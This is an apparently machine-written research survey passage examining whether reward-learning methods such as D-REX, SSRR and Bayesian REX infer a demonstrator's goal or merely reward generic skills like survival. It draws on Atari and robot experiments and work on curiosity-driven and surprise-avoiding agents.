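### Better than the demonstrator in eight tasks

The new agent beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The table gives five of the nine, with GAIL for comparison.

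| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 85.2 |
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 2,700.2 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 737.5 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 |

Each D-REX figure is the average score of the best of three training runs. The Hopper result had a standard deviation of 1,574 across trajectories, which is more than its lead over the best demonstration. The Q*bert agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its score is weak evidence of whether the reward matched the demonstrator's intentions. Pong was the only failure, and the only game in which a constant-reward baseline did better than D-REX.

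The agents were reliable as well as good on average. In six of the seven Atari games, their worst trajectory scored higher than the demonstrator's worst. A reward for staying in control would produce this pattern, but so would an accurate estimate of the game's true reward.

Brown and colleagues also checked the learned rewards directly, by comparing predicted and true returns on trajectories from PPO agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator. The two agreed fairly well in most tasks. But those agents had trained on the same true reward as the demonstrator, so their trajectories probably differed mostly in competence, and a reward for competence alone could have ranked them well.

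### Pairs too close to rank

For the two robots, Brown and colleagues discarded every pair of trajectories whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, which they say made reward learning more stable. With 20 levels spaced 0.05 apart, this removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of different levels, or 45%.

The error formula shows why this would help. The robots' reward networks compared snippets of at most 50 steps. For a clone with β = 0.6, raising the noise from 0 to 0.05 adds only 1.5 errors on average to a 50-step snippet. If errors are independent, the noisier snippet has no more errors than the cleaner one about 42% of the time. Raising the noise to 0.3 adds nine errors on average, and the figure drops to about 4%. Noise levels therefore rank average performance much more reliably than they rank individual snippets.

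Discarding close pairs makes the labels more accurate, but it also removes the comparisons in which the two trajectories show the most similar skill. In the remaining pairs, one policy always has much more control than the other, whereas an observer interested in the goal would want both to have similar control.

### Fitting the noise curve

Equal increases in noise may cause very unequal drops in performance. A robot might run almost normally at ε = 0.2 and fall over at ε = 0.3. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that D-REX ignores this because its loss uses only the order of the noise levels.

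The proof uses three trajectories with increasing noise. If the total rewards for the cleanest and noisiest are fixed, the ranking loss is smallest when the middle total is exactly halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would therefore lead to the same totals as 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof lets each total take any value, but a real reward network would probably give the 1% trajectory nearly the same total as the clean one because they visit nearly the same states, so the distortion should be milder in practice.

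Chen and colleagues then measured how performance falls with noise in five Atari games and five robot tasks, using agents trained with three different algorithms. An S-shaped curve with four parameters described the results well:

σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x_0))) + y_0

Here c sets the size of the drop, k sets how abrupt it is, x_0 is the noise level at its midpoint, and y_0 sets the vertical position of the curve. The average R² was 0.996 for this curve and 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX implies, where 1 is a perfect fit.

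An observer doesn't have the true scores, so she can't fit the curve to them. The method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from a policy's, and trains the policy to make this harder. This produces an initial reward and an initial policy.

SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the initial reward and fits the curve to those scores. A second reward network then learns, by least squares, to give each trajectory the total reward that the curve predicts for its noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also includes noisy behaviour in the first stage, so that the initial reward scores such behaviour more reliably later.

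The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards on three simulated robots.

| Robot | D-REX with its own trajectories | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL trajectories | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, most of the gain came from better trajectories, since D-REX improved almost as much when it used them. On Ant, the gain came from the fitted curve. New agents trained on the SSRR rewards scored 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the agent on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which an observer without the true reward couldn't do.

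A more accurate noise curve doesn't remove the confound, because the curve measures how quickly a policy loses control. Every trajectory at a given noise level has the same target, regardless of where it ended up. The initial reward may contain information about the goal, but it affects the targets only through the curve's four parameters. The correlations can't rule out the confound either, because the unseen test trajectories came from successive checkpoints of an agent trained on the true reward.

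Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The arm's returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball dropped more sharply, which indicates more spin. The arm succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% under the AIRL policy. Topspin is a more specific goal than running forwards, so this is better evidence that a noise-based reward can capture what a demonstrator is trying to do. But cleaner contact with the ball might improve both speed and spin, and Chen and colleagues measured these only on successful strokes.

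### Other ways to degrade a policy

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) identifies two problems with injecting noise. The effect of noise depends on its timing, since a random action does little while a robot is idle but can ruin a manoeuvre. Some policies are also worse than a random one. For example, a simulated cheetah that runs backwards scores lower than one that acts at random and stays roughly where it is.

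A backward runner may be as skilful as a forward runner and differ only in its goal. Adding random actions to a forward runner won't produce a backward runner, so noise-ranked data contain few if any examples of skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong goal. Such examples would show the observer that the demonstrator wants more than skill.

Chen and colleagues trained deliberately weak imitators instead of adding noise, using fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a penalty that pushes the network's weights towards zero. On HalfCheetah, the penalty led to a correlation of 0.996 and an agent that scored 8,022, far above SSRR's 2,853. On Ant, the agents from all three versions scored less than the average demonstration. The strength of the penalty did not reliably predict performance, since penalties of 1 and 100 both gave good policies while a penalty of 10 gave one that acted at random. Even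 when the imitators are ranked correctly, a weaker one is likely to be worse at nearly everything, so these methods share the confound.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) changes which decisions the noise affects. The task is capture-the-flag between teams of two boats. The demonstrator chooses among options such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and a fixed controller drives the boats. The noise replaces only the choice of option, so the boats steer equally well at every noise level. This keeps one generic skill, steering, constant across the ranking, although tactical skill still declines with noise.

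Crowley and colleagues also drop any pair in which the less noisy trajectory had a lower score or a worse result than the noisier one. This filter adds information about the goal that isn't in the noise levels, but the observer has to know how the game is scored. In an example game, their learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when its opponents captured one, while D-REX's reward didn't clearly track either event.

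Crowley and colleagues attribute part of D-REX's trouble to its rule that the preferred snippet must start no earlier than the other. When both games end in defeat, this rule can rank the disastrous end of the less noisy game above the promising start of the noisier one. They report no agent trained on the new reward. The boats that played three real games on the Charles River used the cloned policy, and they won one, lost one and drew one.

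Noise can also help choose between existing rewards. In *PROF* (2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and half of each candidate's score depends on whether it puts noisy trajectories below a threshold set by expert demonstrations. *PROF* adds no noise to the last transition, because that transition often decides whether the attempt succeeded and noise there could change the outcome. As a result, a candidate that depends only on the last transition can't distinguish a trajectory from its noisy copy, so this half of the score favours candidates that reward how the agent acts along the way.

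*Vintix* (2025) imitates learning by adding noise to an expert policy. Each trajectory starts with mostly random actions, and the noise gradually decreases, so the policy seems to improve. A steady reduction often led to an abrupt jump from random to expert performance, so some tasks needed a carefully tuned noise schedule. With that tuning, the reward curves closely resembled real learning histories.

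A noisy expert and a real learner can behave differently even when their curves are similar. A real learner can go through a stage of doing something systematically different from the expert, as when the HalfCheetah learner in the T-REX experiments crawled before it tried to run upright. A noisy expert only mixes expert actions with random ones, so its apparent progress consists entirely of regaining control.

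## How much of the learned reward is survival time

Survival is the easiest generic skill to test for, because an experimenter can reward an agent only for staying alive. Brown and colleagues trained such an agent to check D-REX, their method of ranking trajectories by injected noise. The survival-only agent beat the best demonstration in three of seven Atari games, although its reward contained no information about the demonstrator.

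### How time alive enters the reward

A constant positive reward fits a ranking of whole episodes if the better ones last longer. It doesn't help to rank clips of equal length, because it adds the same amount to both totals and the ranking loss depends only on the difference between them. But this also means the loss can't determine the constant. Suppose an inferred reward gives an idle agent −0.1 per step and a busy one 0.1. Adding 0.2 to every step leaves the loss unchanged, but the idle agent now gets 0.1 per step. Since an agent earns nothing after an episode ends, this change makes an idle agent better off prolonging the episode instead of ending it.

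In the Atari experiments with T-REX and D-REX, the researchers passed the reward network's output x through a sigmoid before training the new agent, to avoid problems of scale:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. An output of −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. The agent therefore receives some reward on even the worst screen, but none after it dies.

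With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.5 per step can expect about 50 points from a long future, and it loses all of them if it dies. Moving to a better screen for one step gains less than 1 point. Screen content still matters over a longer period, since raising the average reward from 0.5 to nearly 1 adds almost 50 points.

### The sign of the reward

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect in adversarial imitation, which doesn't use rankings. Methods such as GAIL and AIRL base the imitator's reward on D, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert.

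One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. With another, log D, an imitator can do better by ending the episode early, because the reward is never positive. AIRL uses the difference, log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign. But early in training the classifier easily recognises the imitator's steps, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to finish early instead of imitating.

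A positive reward can make an imitator prefer a detour. In a small example, an expert walks from a starting square to a middle square and then to the goal. Another agent walks to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. For each step, a fully trained classifier sets D to the step's frequency in the expert's behaviour divided by the sum of its frequencies in both agents' behaviour.

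| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of other agent's steps | D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the first reward twice.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained classifier, which gave D = 0.5 for every step and so a constant reward of 0.69. On the one-legged Hopper, an agent trained on this reward scored about 1,000 without seeing any demonstrations. This was a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's standard reward includes 1 point for each step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would also score about 1,000.

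The bonus hurt performance in tasks where speed mattered. A simulated arm had to reach a block, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward, the imitator failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

The remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues is to treat "the episode has ended" as a state and learn a reward r_end for it. Finishing at step T is then worth

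r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

If experts finish quickly, the ended state appears often in their data, and the classifier gives it a high reward. With this change and a more efficient training algorithm, the imitator quickly learned both arm tasks.

This corrects a bias that comes from the formula, but it wouldn't remove a correlation in the data. A ranking method could pad short episodes with the ended state until all were equally long, but if the better attempts had lasted longer, the ended state would appear mostly in the worse ones. The method would then learn a low reward for that state, and the learner would still appear to value staying alive.

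### Long episodes and safe states

A constant reward gives a submarine in Seaquest the same amount whether the sea around it is empty or a shark is about to hit it, while a reward for safe states gives less when the shark is close. Both encourage survival, but they have different sources. The constant comes from the sigmoid or from episode lengths. The reward for safety can come from the ranking loss even when all clips are equally long, because clumsy play contains more narrow escapes.

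A learned reward that favors safe states can reflect only survival time. Suppose each step alive is worth 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A state from which the agent will live 10 more steps is then worth 9.6 points, and one from which it will live 100 more is worth 63. A network that learned these values would respond strongly to nearby enemies and give quite different rewards to different screens.

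Brown and colleagues found that D-REX, like T-REX, gave its lowest reward in Seaquest to a screen in which an enemy was about to hit the submarine. A forecast of remaining lifetime would also be low for that screen. Comparing the learned reward with a constant reward can therefore rule out a flat bonus for time alive, but not a reward for safety.

### One point per step

Brown and colleagues ran the comparison because they worried that the sigmoid, which makes every reward positive, might explain D-REX's success. Atari games usually reward players who stay alive, so any positive reward might be enough to produce good play. The constant-reward baseline received a reward of 1 for every observation and otherwise used the same setup as D-REX.

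| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward | Constant reward as % of D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 77% |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 73% |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | – |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 | 0.1% |
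| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 56% |

Training on the constant reward was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, and the average demonstration in Space Invaders. In the first three games, then, evidence that D-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted has to come from its lead over this baseline, because an agent can outperform the demonstrator without inferring that.

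That lead is hard to judge precisely. D-REX's Beam Rider average has a standard error of about 500 across its 20 trajectories, so a gap of more than 1,600 is unlikely to come from luck in those episodes. But that average comes from the best of three training runs, and Brown and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed or how much the baseline's scores varied. The baseline's win at Pong is less certain, because the 4.2-point gap is only about twice the standard error of D-REX's average.

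Brown and colleagues explain the two near-zero scores by noting that a player of Enduro or Seaquest can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. A later paper, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), reports how long an inactive agent lasts. In Seaquest it lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, which fits the explanation. But it lasted equally long in Beam Rider, where the constant-reward agent scored 5,583.5. Being able to idle forever doesn't stop an agent from playing unless the training algorithm settles on idling.

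In Enduro, the inactive agent lasted only 3,322 steps. Weak agents with scores of 7 and 26 lasted just as long, and one with a score of 145 lasted slightly longer. A beginner that overtakes a few more cars therefore gains no extra time, so a constant reward does not reward it for improving. This may explain the score of 0 better than the idea that an idle episode never ends.

### Why 77% is not a share of the reward

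The 77% figure for Beam Rider compares two agents' game scores, so it doesn't show what share of D-REX's learned reward is for survival. If D-REX had recovered the game's scoring rule exactly and its agent had still reached 7,220, the constant-reward agent would also have reached 77% of that score, even though the learned reward gave nothing for survival.

The percentage depends largely on how many points the game gives a player for staying alive, directly or indirectly. In Breakout, for example, a player has to keep hitting the ball to stay alive, and the ball scores points by breaking bricks.

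A low percentage can mislead in the other direction. If the reward were 1 point per step plus 0.2 for each enemy destroyed, nearly all the agent's points would come from staying alive. But whenever two actions were equally safe, it would choose the one that destroyed an enemy, and its score might be many times that of the constant-reward agent.

A ratio of scores also needs a meaningful zero. In Pong, the constant-reward agent did better than D-REX, scoring −5.3 against −9.5, which gives a ratio of 56%. The ratio is the same in Space Invaders, where the constant-reward agent did worse than D-REX.

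### Demonstrations of doing nothing

Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX is "not simply rewarding longer episodes" and that it also rewards behaviour that follows the demonstrator's intention. They support this with attention maps, made in the same way as T-REX's. In Breakout, the network responded mainly to the remaining bricks, and in Seaquest to the submarine and nearby enemies. In Enduro, the lowest-reward screen showed the player's car falling behind another. In Pong, however, the network also responded to artefacts outside the playing field, and the researchers could not interpret the map for Q*bert.

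The maps and the scores together show that the learned reward wasn't a flat bonus. The best evidence that it contained something more specific comes from Enduro, where D-REX beat the best demonstration and its learned reward appears to have tracked overtaking.

However, D-REX had an advantage in the games where inactivity is a danger. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of 500 steps in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else, including random play. Without these recordings, the learned reward often gave a small bonus just for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen and collected it almost indefinitely.

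The recordings work because an idle player stays alive for 500 steps but still ranks last, so a constant reward can no longer explain the order. D-REX also learns from them that idling is bad, which a constant-reward agent cannot learn. Some of D-REX's lead in Seaquest and Enduro may therefore come from these four recordings rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. Per-game results for D-REX without the recordings would show how much.

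Brown and colleagues acknowledge that ranking inactivity last adds domain knowledge, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in a very risky situation. The recordings of inactivity also correct only for survival by doing nothing. They don't resemble an agent that moves constantly and avoids every enemy without trying to score.

### Long games of Pong

In Pong, an episode ends when either player reaches 21 points, so closer games last longer. A player who loses by 16 has played 26 points, and one who loses by 6 has played 36. A 21–20 game takes 41 points, but a 21–0 win takes only 21.

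T-REX learned from games that the player lost by 15.6 points on average and by 6 at best. Among such games, those with better results last longer. The learned reward overfitted to this pattern, so it favoured long games with no clear winner. Rewarding long games helps a bad player improve, but it would discourage a good player from winning quickly.

The noise-based ranking has a similar flaw. D-REX's demonstrator won by about 4 points on average, and a game with that margin lasts 38 points. A random player loses nearly every point, so its games last only about 21. Less noise therefore usually means a longer game, which may be why a constant reward did no worse than D-REX.

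### Whether uncertainty exposes an idle agent

A ranking usually fits many reward functions, only some of which reward an idle agent. An observer who kept all of them, as Bayesian REX (Brown et al., 2020) does, might notice that the ranking leaves the value of idling uncertain.

The method trains a network to describe each screen by 64 features and models the reward as a linear function of them. It draws 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that explain the ranking of 12 demonstrations well. Multiplying a policy's feature counts by each set of weights gives 200,000 predicted returns. Their mean is the best guess of the policy's true return, and their 5th percentile is a lower bound that the true return should exceed with 95% probability if the model is right.

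Brown and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints of an agent trained on the game's score, and to an agent that does nothing.

| Game | Steps survived by idle agent | Idle agent's mean | Best checkpoint's mean | Idle agent's bound | Weakest checkpoint's bound | Best checkpoint's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
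| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 55.8 | 842.5 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 | 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 |

("Best checkpoint" here means the most trained, which also had the highest true score.)

The idle agent scored 0 in every game, but in the three games where idling lasts a long time, its mean under the learned reward was higher than the best checkpoint's. In Beam Rider, the bound placed it clearly below all four checkpoints. In Breakout, it was below the better checkpoints but above the weakest. In Seaquest, the bound failed and placed it far above all four.

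The result in Seaquest was wrong because the sampled rewards gave an idle submarine about as much per step, on average, as one that fought well. The agent that survived longer therefore got the higher mean. Dividing the means by episode length gives 0.0247 per step for the idle agent and 0.0246 for the best checkpoint. In Beam Rider, the idle agent earned about a twelfth as much per step as the weakest checkpoint but lasted 73 times as long.

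These rewards didn't pass through a sigmoid, so the sigmoid can't have caused the problem. Bayesian REX compares total rewards over whole episodes, so an episode's length directly affects the comparison. It also rejects any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative total. If the remaining weights fit the ranking, every better demonstration has a positive total, so an agent that keeps behaving like a demonstrator earns more reward by surviving longer.

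A good policy can also have a low bound. In Breakout, an agent trained on the single most probable reward scored 401, far more than any demonstration, but its bound was −370.2, much lower than the idle agent's. Brown and colleagues suggest that the bound was low because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks. Unfamiliar behaviour lowers the bound whether it is good or bad, and a long episode magnifies the effect.

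They also tried two other ways to estimate uncertainty. Five separately trained T-REX networks gave the idle agent a very low bound in Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed, but in Beam Rider they gave the best checkpoint a lower bound than the weakest one. A method that randomly switches off parts of one network often failed to detect the idle agent's risk, and in Breakout it gave that agent the highest bound.

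A direct comparison was more reliable. After Brown and colleagues added one idle recording to the Seaquest demonstrations and ranked it last, the idle agent's bound dropped from 842.5 to −578.2. In Breakout, they added one idle recording as the worst example and one recording from the agent that scored 401 as the best, and both agents then fell on the correct side of the checkpoints. Someone who knew the aim of the game had to supply these rankings, and an observer still trying to infer a learner's goal may not know whether idling is a failure.

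### Separating length from what happens on screen

The checkpoint results allow a rough estimate of how much the learned reward depends on episode length. In Beam Rider, the best checkpoint's predicted total was 3.37 times the weakest checkpoint's, and its episodes lasted 2.16 times as long. On a log scale, length therefore accounts for ln 2.16 / ln 3.37, or 63%, of the increase, and higher predicted reward per step accounts for the rest. The same calculation for the true game score gives length a 46% share.

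| Game | Increase in learned reward due to length | Increase in true score due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 89% | 77% |
| Breakout | 73% | 53% |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 46% |
| Space Invaders | 36% | 39% |
| Enduro | 33% | 5% |

Length mattered more for the learned reward than for the true score in four of the five games. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step would change these percentages, but the constant isn't arbitrary here because it affects how much an agent gains by staying alive. The percentages come from one set of demonstrations per game and are averaged over all the sampled rewards.

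Brown and colleagues checked this more directly on Space Invaders. One of them played the game in eight ways, five of which appear below, and they compared the predictions for whole episodes with those for the first 600 steps.

| How the person played | Score | Steps | Mean prediction, whole episode | Mean prediction, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well as possible | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
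| Shot only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fired rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Hid behind a barrier and never fired | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Fired but tried to miss | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

Over whole episodes, the learned reward ranked hiding above both the styles that scored 315 and 210. With episode length fixed, the three highest-scoring styles moved to the top, although two were in the wrong order. The learned reward therefore did contain information about shooting aliens, which episode length had obscured. But hiding still earned 68% as much as playing well over the same number of steps.

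An earlier version of Bayesian REX had produced an agent that survived without trying to score. In Beam Rider, it moved quickly left and right to stay between two of the enemies' lines of fire, which kept it alive for a very long time. Brown and colleagues used the later version of the reward to compare this agent's first 2,000 steps with those of two other agents.

| Agent | True score | Mean prediction | Bound |
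|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the later Bayesian REX reward | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Dodged between the lines of fire | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The later reward correctly ranked the dodging agent last, but still gave it 78% as much as an agent with nearly a thousand times its score. It also ranked the agent trained on this reward well above the one trained on the game's score, even though the latter had scored more than three times as many points. All three recordings were equally long, so a flat bonus for time alive can't explain that mistake.

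## Benchmarks where the task coincides with a generic skill

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots, where the task was to run forwards, which is largely a generic skill. A reward for movement alone could therefore have led to a good score.

A high score is stronger evidence that the inferred reward is correct when an agent would rarely reach that score without knowing the goal. Suppose a correct inferred reward leads to a high score 90% of the time. If an agent with no information about the goal gets a high score 10% of the time, a high score multiplies the odds that the inference was correct by nine. If such an agent gets one 60% of the time, a high score multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

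Direction is the one part of the robots' task that isn't generic. HalfCheetah and Hopper can move only forwards or backwards, and the T-REX agents went forwards, so the inferred reward must have contained some information about direction. But every learner in the data was trained to run forwards, so the experiment doesn't test whether T-REX could infer the correct direction from a learner rewarded for running backwards.

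### Agents driven only by curiosity

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any task reward. A neural network f predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the current screen, a_t is the action, and φ converts a screen into a shorter list of features. The network keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so familiar places soon stop giving reward and the agent has to find something new to get more.

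The researchers also hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because an agent that can tell when it has died can do well at Breakout just by living longer. To the curious agents, death was just another transition, back to the start of the game. They still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there gave them little curiosity reward.

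One version of φ came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken. With these features, the curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% with features from an untrained network. In some games, the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses.

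Breakout shows why this can happen. Each missing brick makes the pattern on the screen more complicated and harder to predict, and running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen before. Curiosity therefore rewards the agent for breaking bricks and staying alive, as the game does. Burda and colleagues suggest that this overlap is common in games because designers use rewards to guide players towards new things.

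However, beating random play is a low standard, and curiosity failed to meet it in at least a quarter of the games. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than a random one. In Pong, its rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. Players need to return the ball to win, but Pong separates that skill from the goal of winning in a way that Breakout doesn't.

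A four-legged Ant robot also learned something like walking from curiosity alone. The standard reward measures progress along a track, but a curious robot can walk in any direction, so Burda and colleagues offer a video as evidence instead of a score. This result supports treating walking as a generic skill and the direction of walking as part of the goal.

Another experiment used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the room, while an agent that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Learning became much slower when the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, because the agent could then get unpredictable pictures without going anywhere.

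### How closely scores track exploration and control

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked how strongly an agent's score correlates with measures of exploration and control that don't use the score. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and a Minecraft task in which the player collects wood. One agent did nothing and one acted at random. A third trained on the task reward with PPO. The others used a curiosity method, either ICM or RND, with or without the task reward.

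To make the measures easy to compute, the researchers shrank each image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then calculated three quantities from each agent's whole training history:

- Input entropy is high when the agent sees many different images about equally often.
- Information gain measures how much the agent's experience could have taught it about which images follow which actions.
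- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

The table shows how strongly each correlated with the task reward across agents.

| Environment | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| All four together | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

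The figures for single environments come from only five or seven agents, and Matusch and colleagues present them as exploratory. The Minecraft figures are especially misleading because the four agents that did anything earned nearly identical rewards, so the high correlations mostly reflect the difference between them and the idle agent. Removing the idle agent lowers the correlation with input entropy from 0.98 to about −0.2 in Minecraft, but leaves it at 0.85 in Breakout.

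The scores themselves are easier to interpret. This table gives the average task reward over each agent's whole training.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| ICM curiosity only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND curiosity only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Task reward only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM and task reward | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
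| RND and task reward | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, both agents that never received the task reward did better than the agent trained only on it. In Seaquest, they did about as well as random play, while the agent trained on the task reward earned about five times as much. In Montezuma's Revenge, the task reward was useless on its own because the agent hardly ever found any. An agent trained with RND curiosity found some, and adding the task reward multiplied that amount by about 20.

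A high score in Seaquest or Montezuma's Revenge is therefore better evidence that an agent has information about the goal than a high score in Breakout. T-REX's results fit this pattern, though three games are too few to establish a trend. Its agent beat the best demonstration by much more in Breakout than in Seaquest and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

As evidence about a goal, similarity to human play has the same weakness. Matusch and colleagues compared the images that each agent saw with those that human players saw. Across all four environments, the overlap correlated more strongly with input entropy (0.89) than with task reward (0.67). An agent can therefore resemble a human player because it moves around the game well, whether or not it has the same goal. The researchers caution that they didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

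### Agents that avoid surprise

In some environments, an agent with the opposite of curiosity does well. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the same episode:

r(s_t) = log p(s_t)

where p is a probability model that the agent refits after every step. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6.

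A surprise-avoiding agent could score well in a quiet environment by standing still, so Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become less predictable when the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, new pieces keep falling and fill the board with new patterns unless the player clears rows. The agent learned near-perfect play with no deaths, matching an agent trained on the task reward, which was −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. In two Doom scenarios, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids fell less often at the edge of a cliff, on a moving treadmill and on a pedestal under bombardment.

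Curious agents got worse at the same tasks. In Tetris they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and in the cliff and pedestal tasks they jumped off. Exploration therefore coincides with the task in Breakout but conflicts with it in Tetris. Keeping the world predictable coincides with the task in Tetris, but conflicts with it in environments where little happens until the agent acts.

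To predict where surprise avoidance would work, Berseth and colleagues measured how much a curious agent raised the entropy of visited states above that of random play. They then added the change produced by a surprise-avoiding agent, which is usually negative. The total was −10.4 for Tetris and −8.3 for Space Invaders, but +14.3 for Berzerk. Most of the Atari games they examined had no clearly negative total, so they expected surprise avoidance to do poorly on most Atari games.

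The agent also had trouble when a predictable state was hard to find. In a haunted house with a safe room at the far end, it explored enough to reach the room only when given a bonus for visiting new places. On the treadmill, it didn't learn a good walking gait without a curiosity bonus.

The researchers could also give the Tetris agent a goal by starting its probability model with a picture of the board they wanted, either a solid box or a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the pieces to resemble the picture. An agent's ordinary Tetris score would be a poor guide to which picture it had been given, since every agent has to place pieces carefully and avoid filling the board.

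### Offline agents with the wrong reward labels

Curious and surprise-avoiding agents have a reward that encourages some kind of competence. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that agents can do well even when the reward is plainly wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each labelled with a reward, without trying actions itself. The researchers replaced the true labels with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true labels multiplied by −1.

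The experiments covered five algorithms on 15 datasets of robot movement and 15 of robot manipulation. The table gives some results for ATAC, one of the algorithms. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | Average in the data | Behavioural cloning | True labels | Zeros | Random labels | Negated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
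| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
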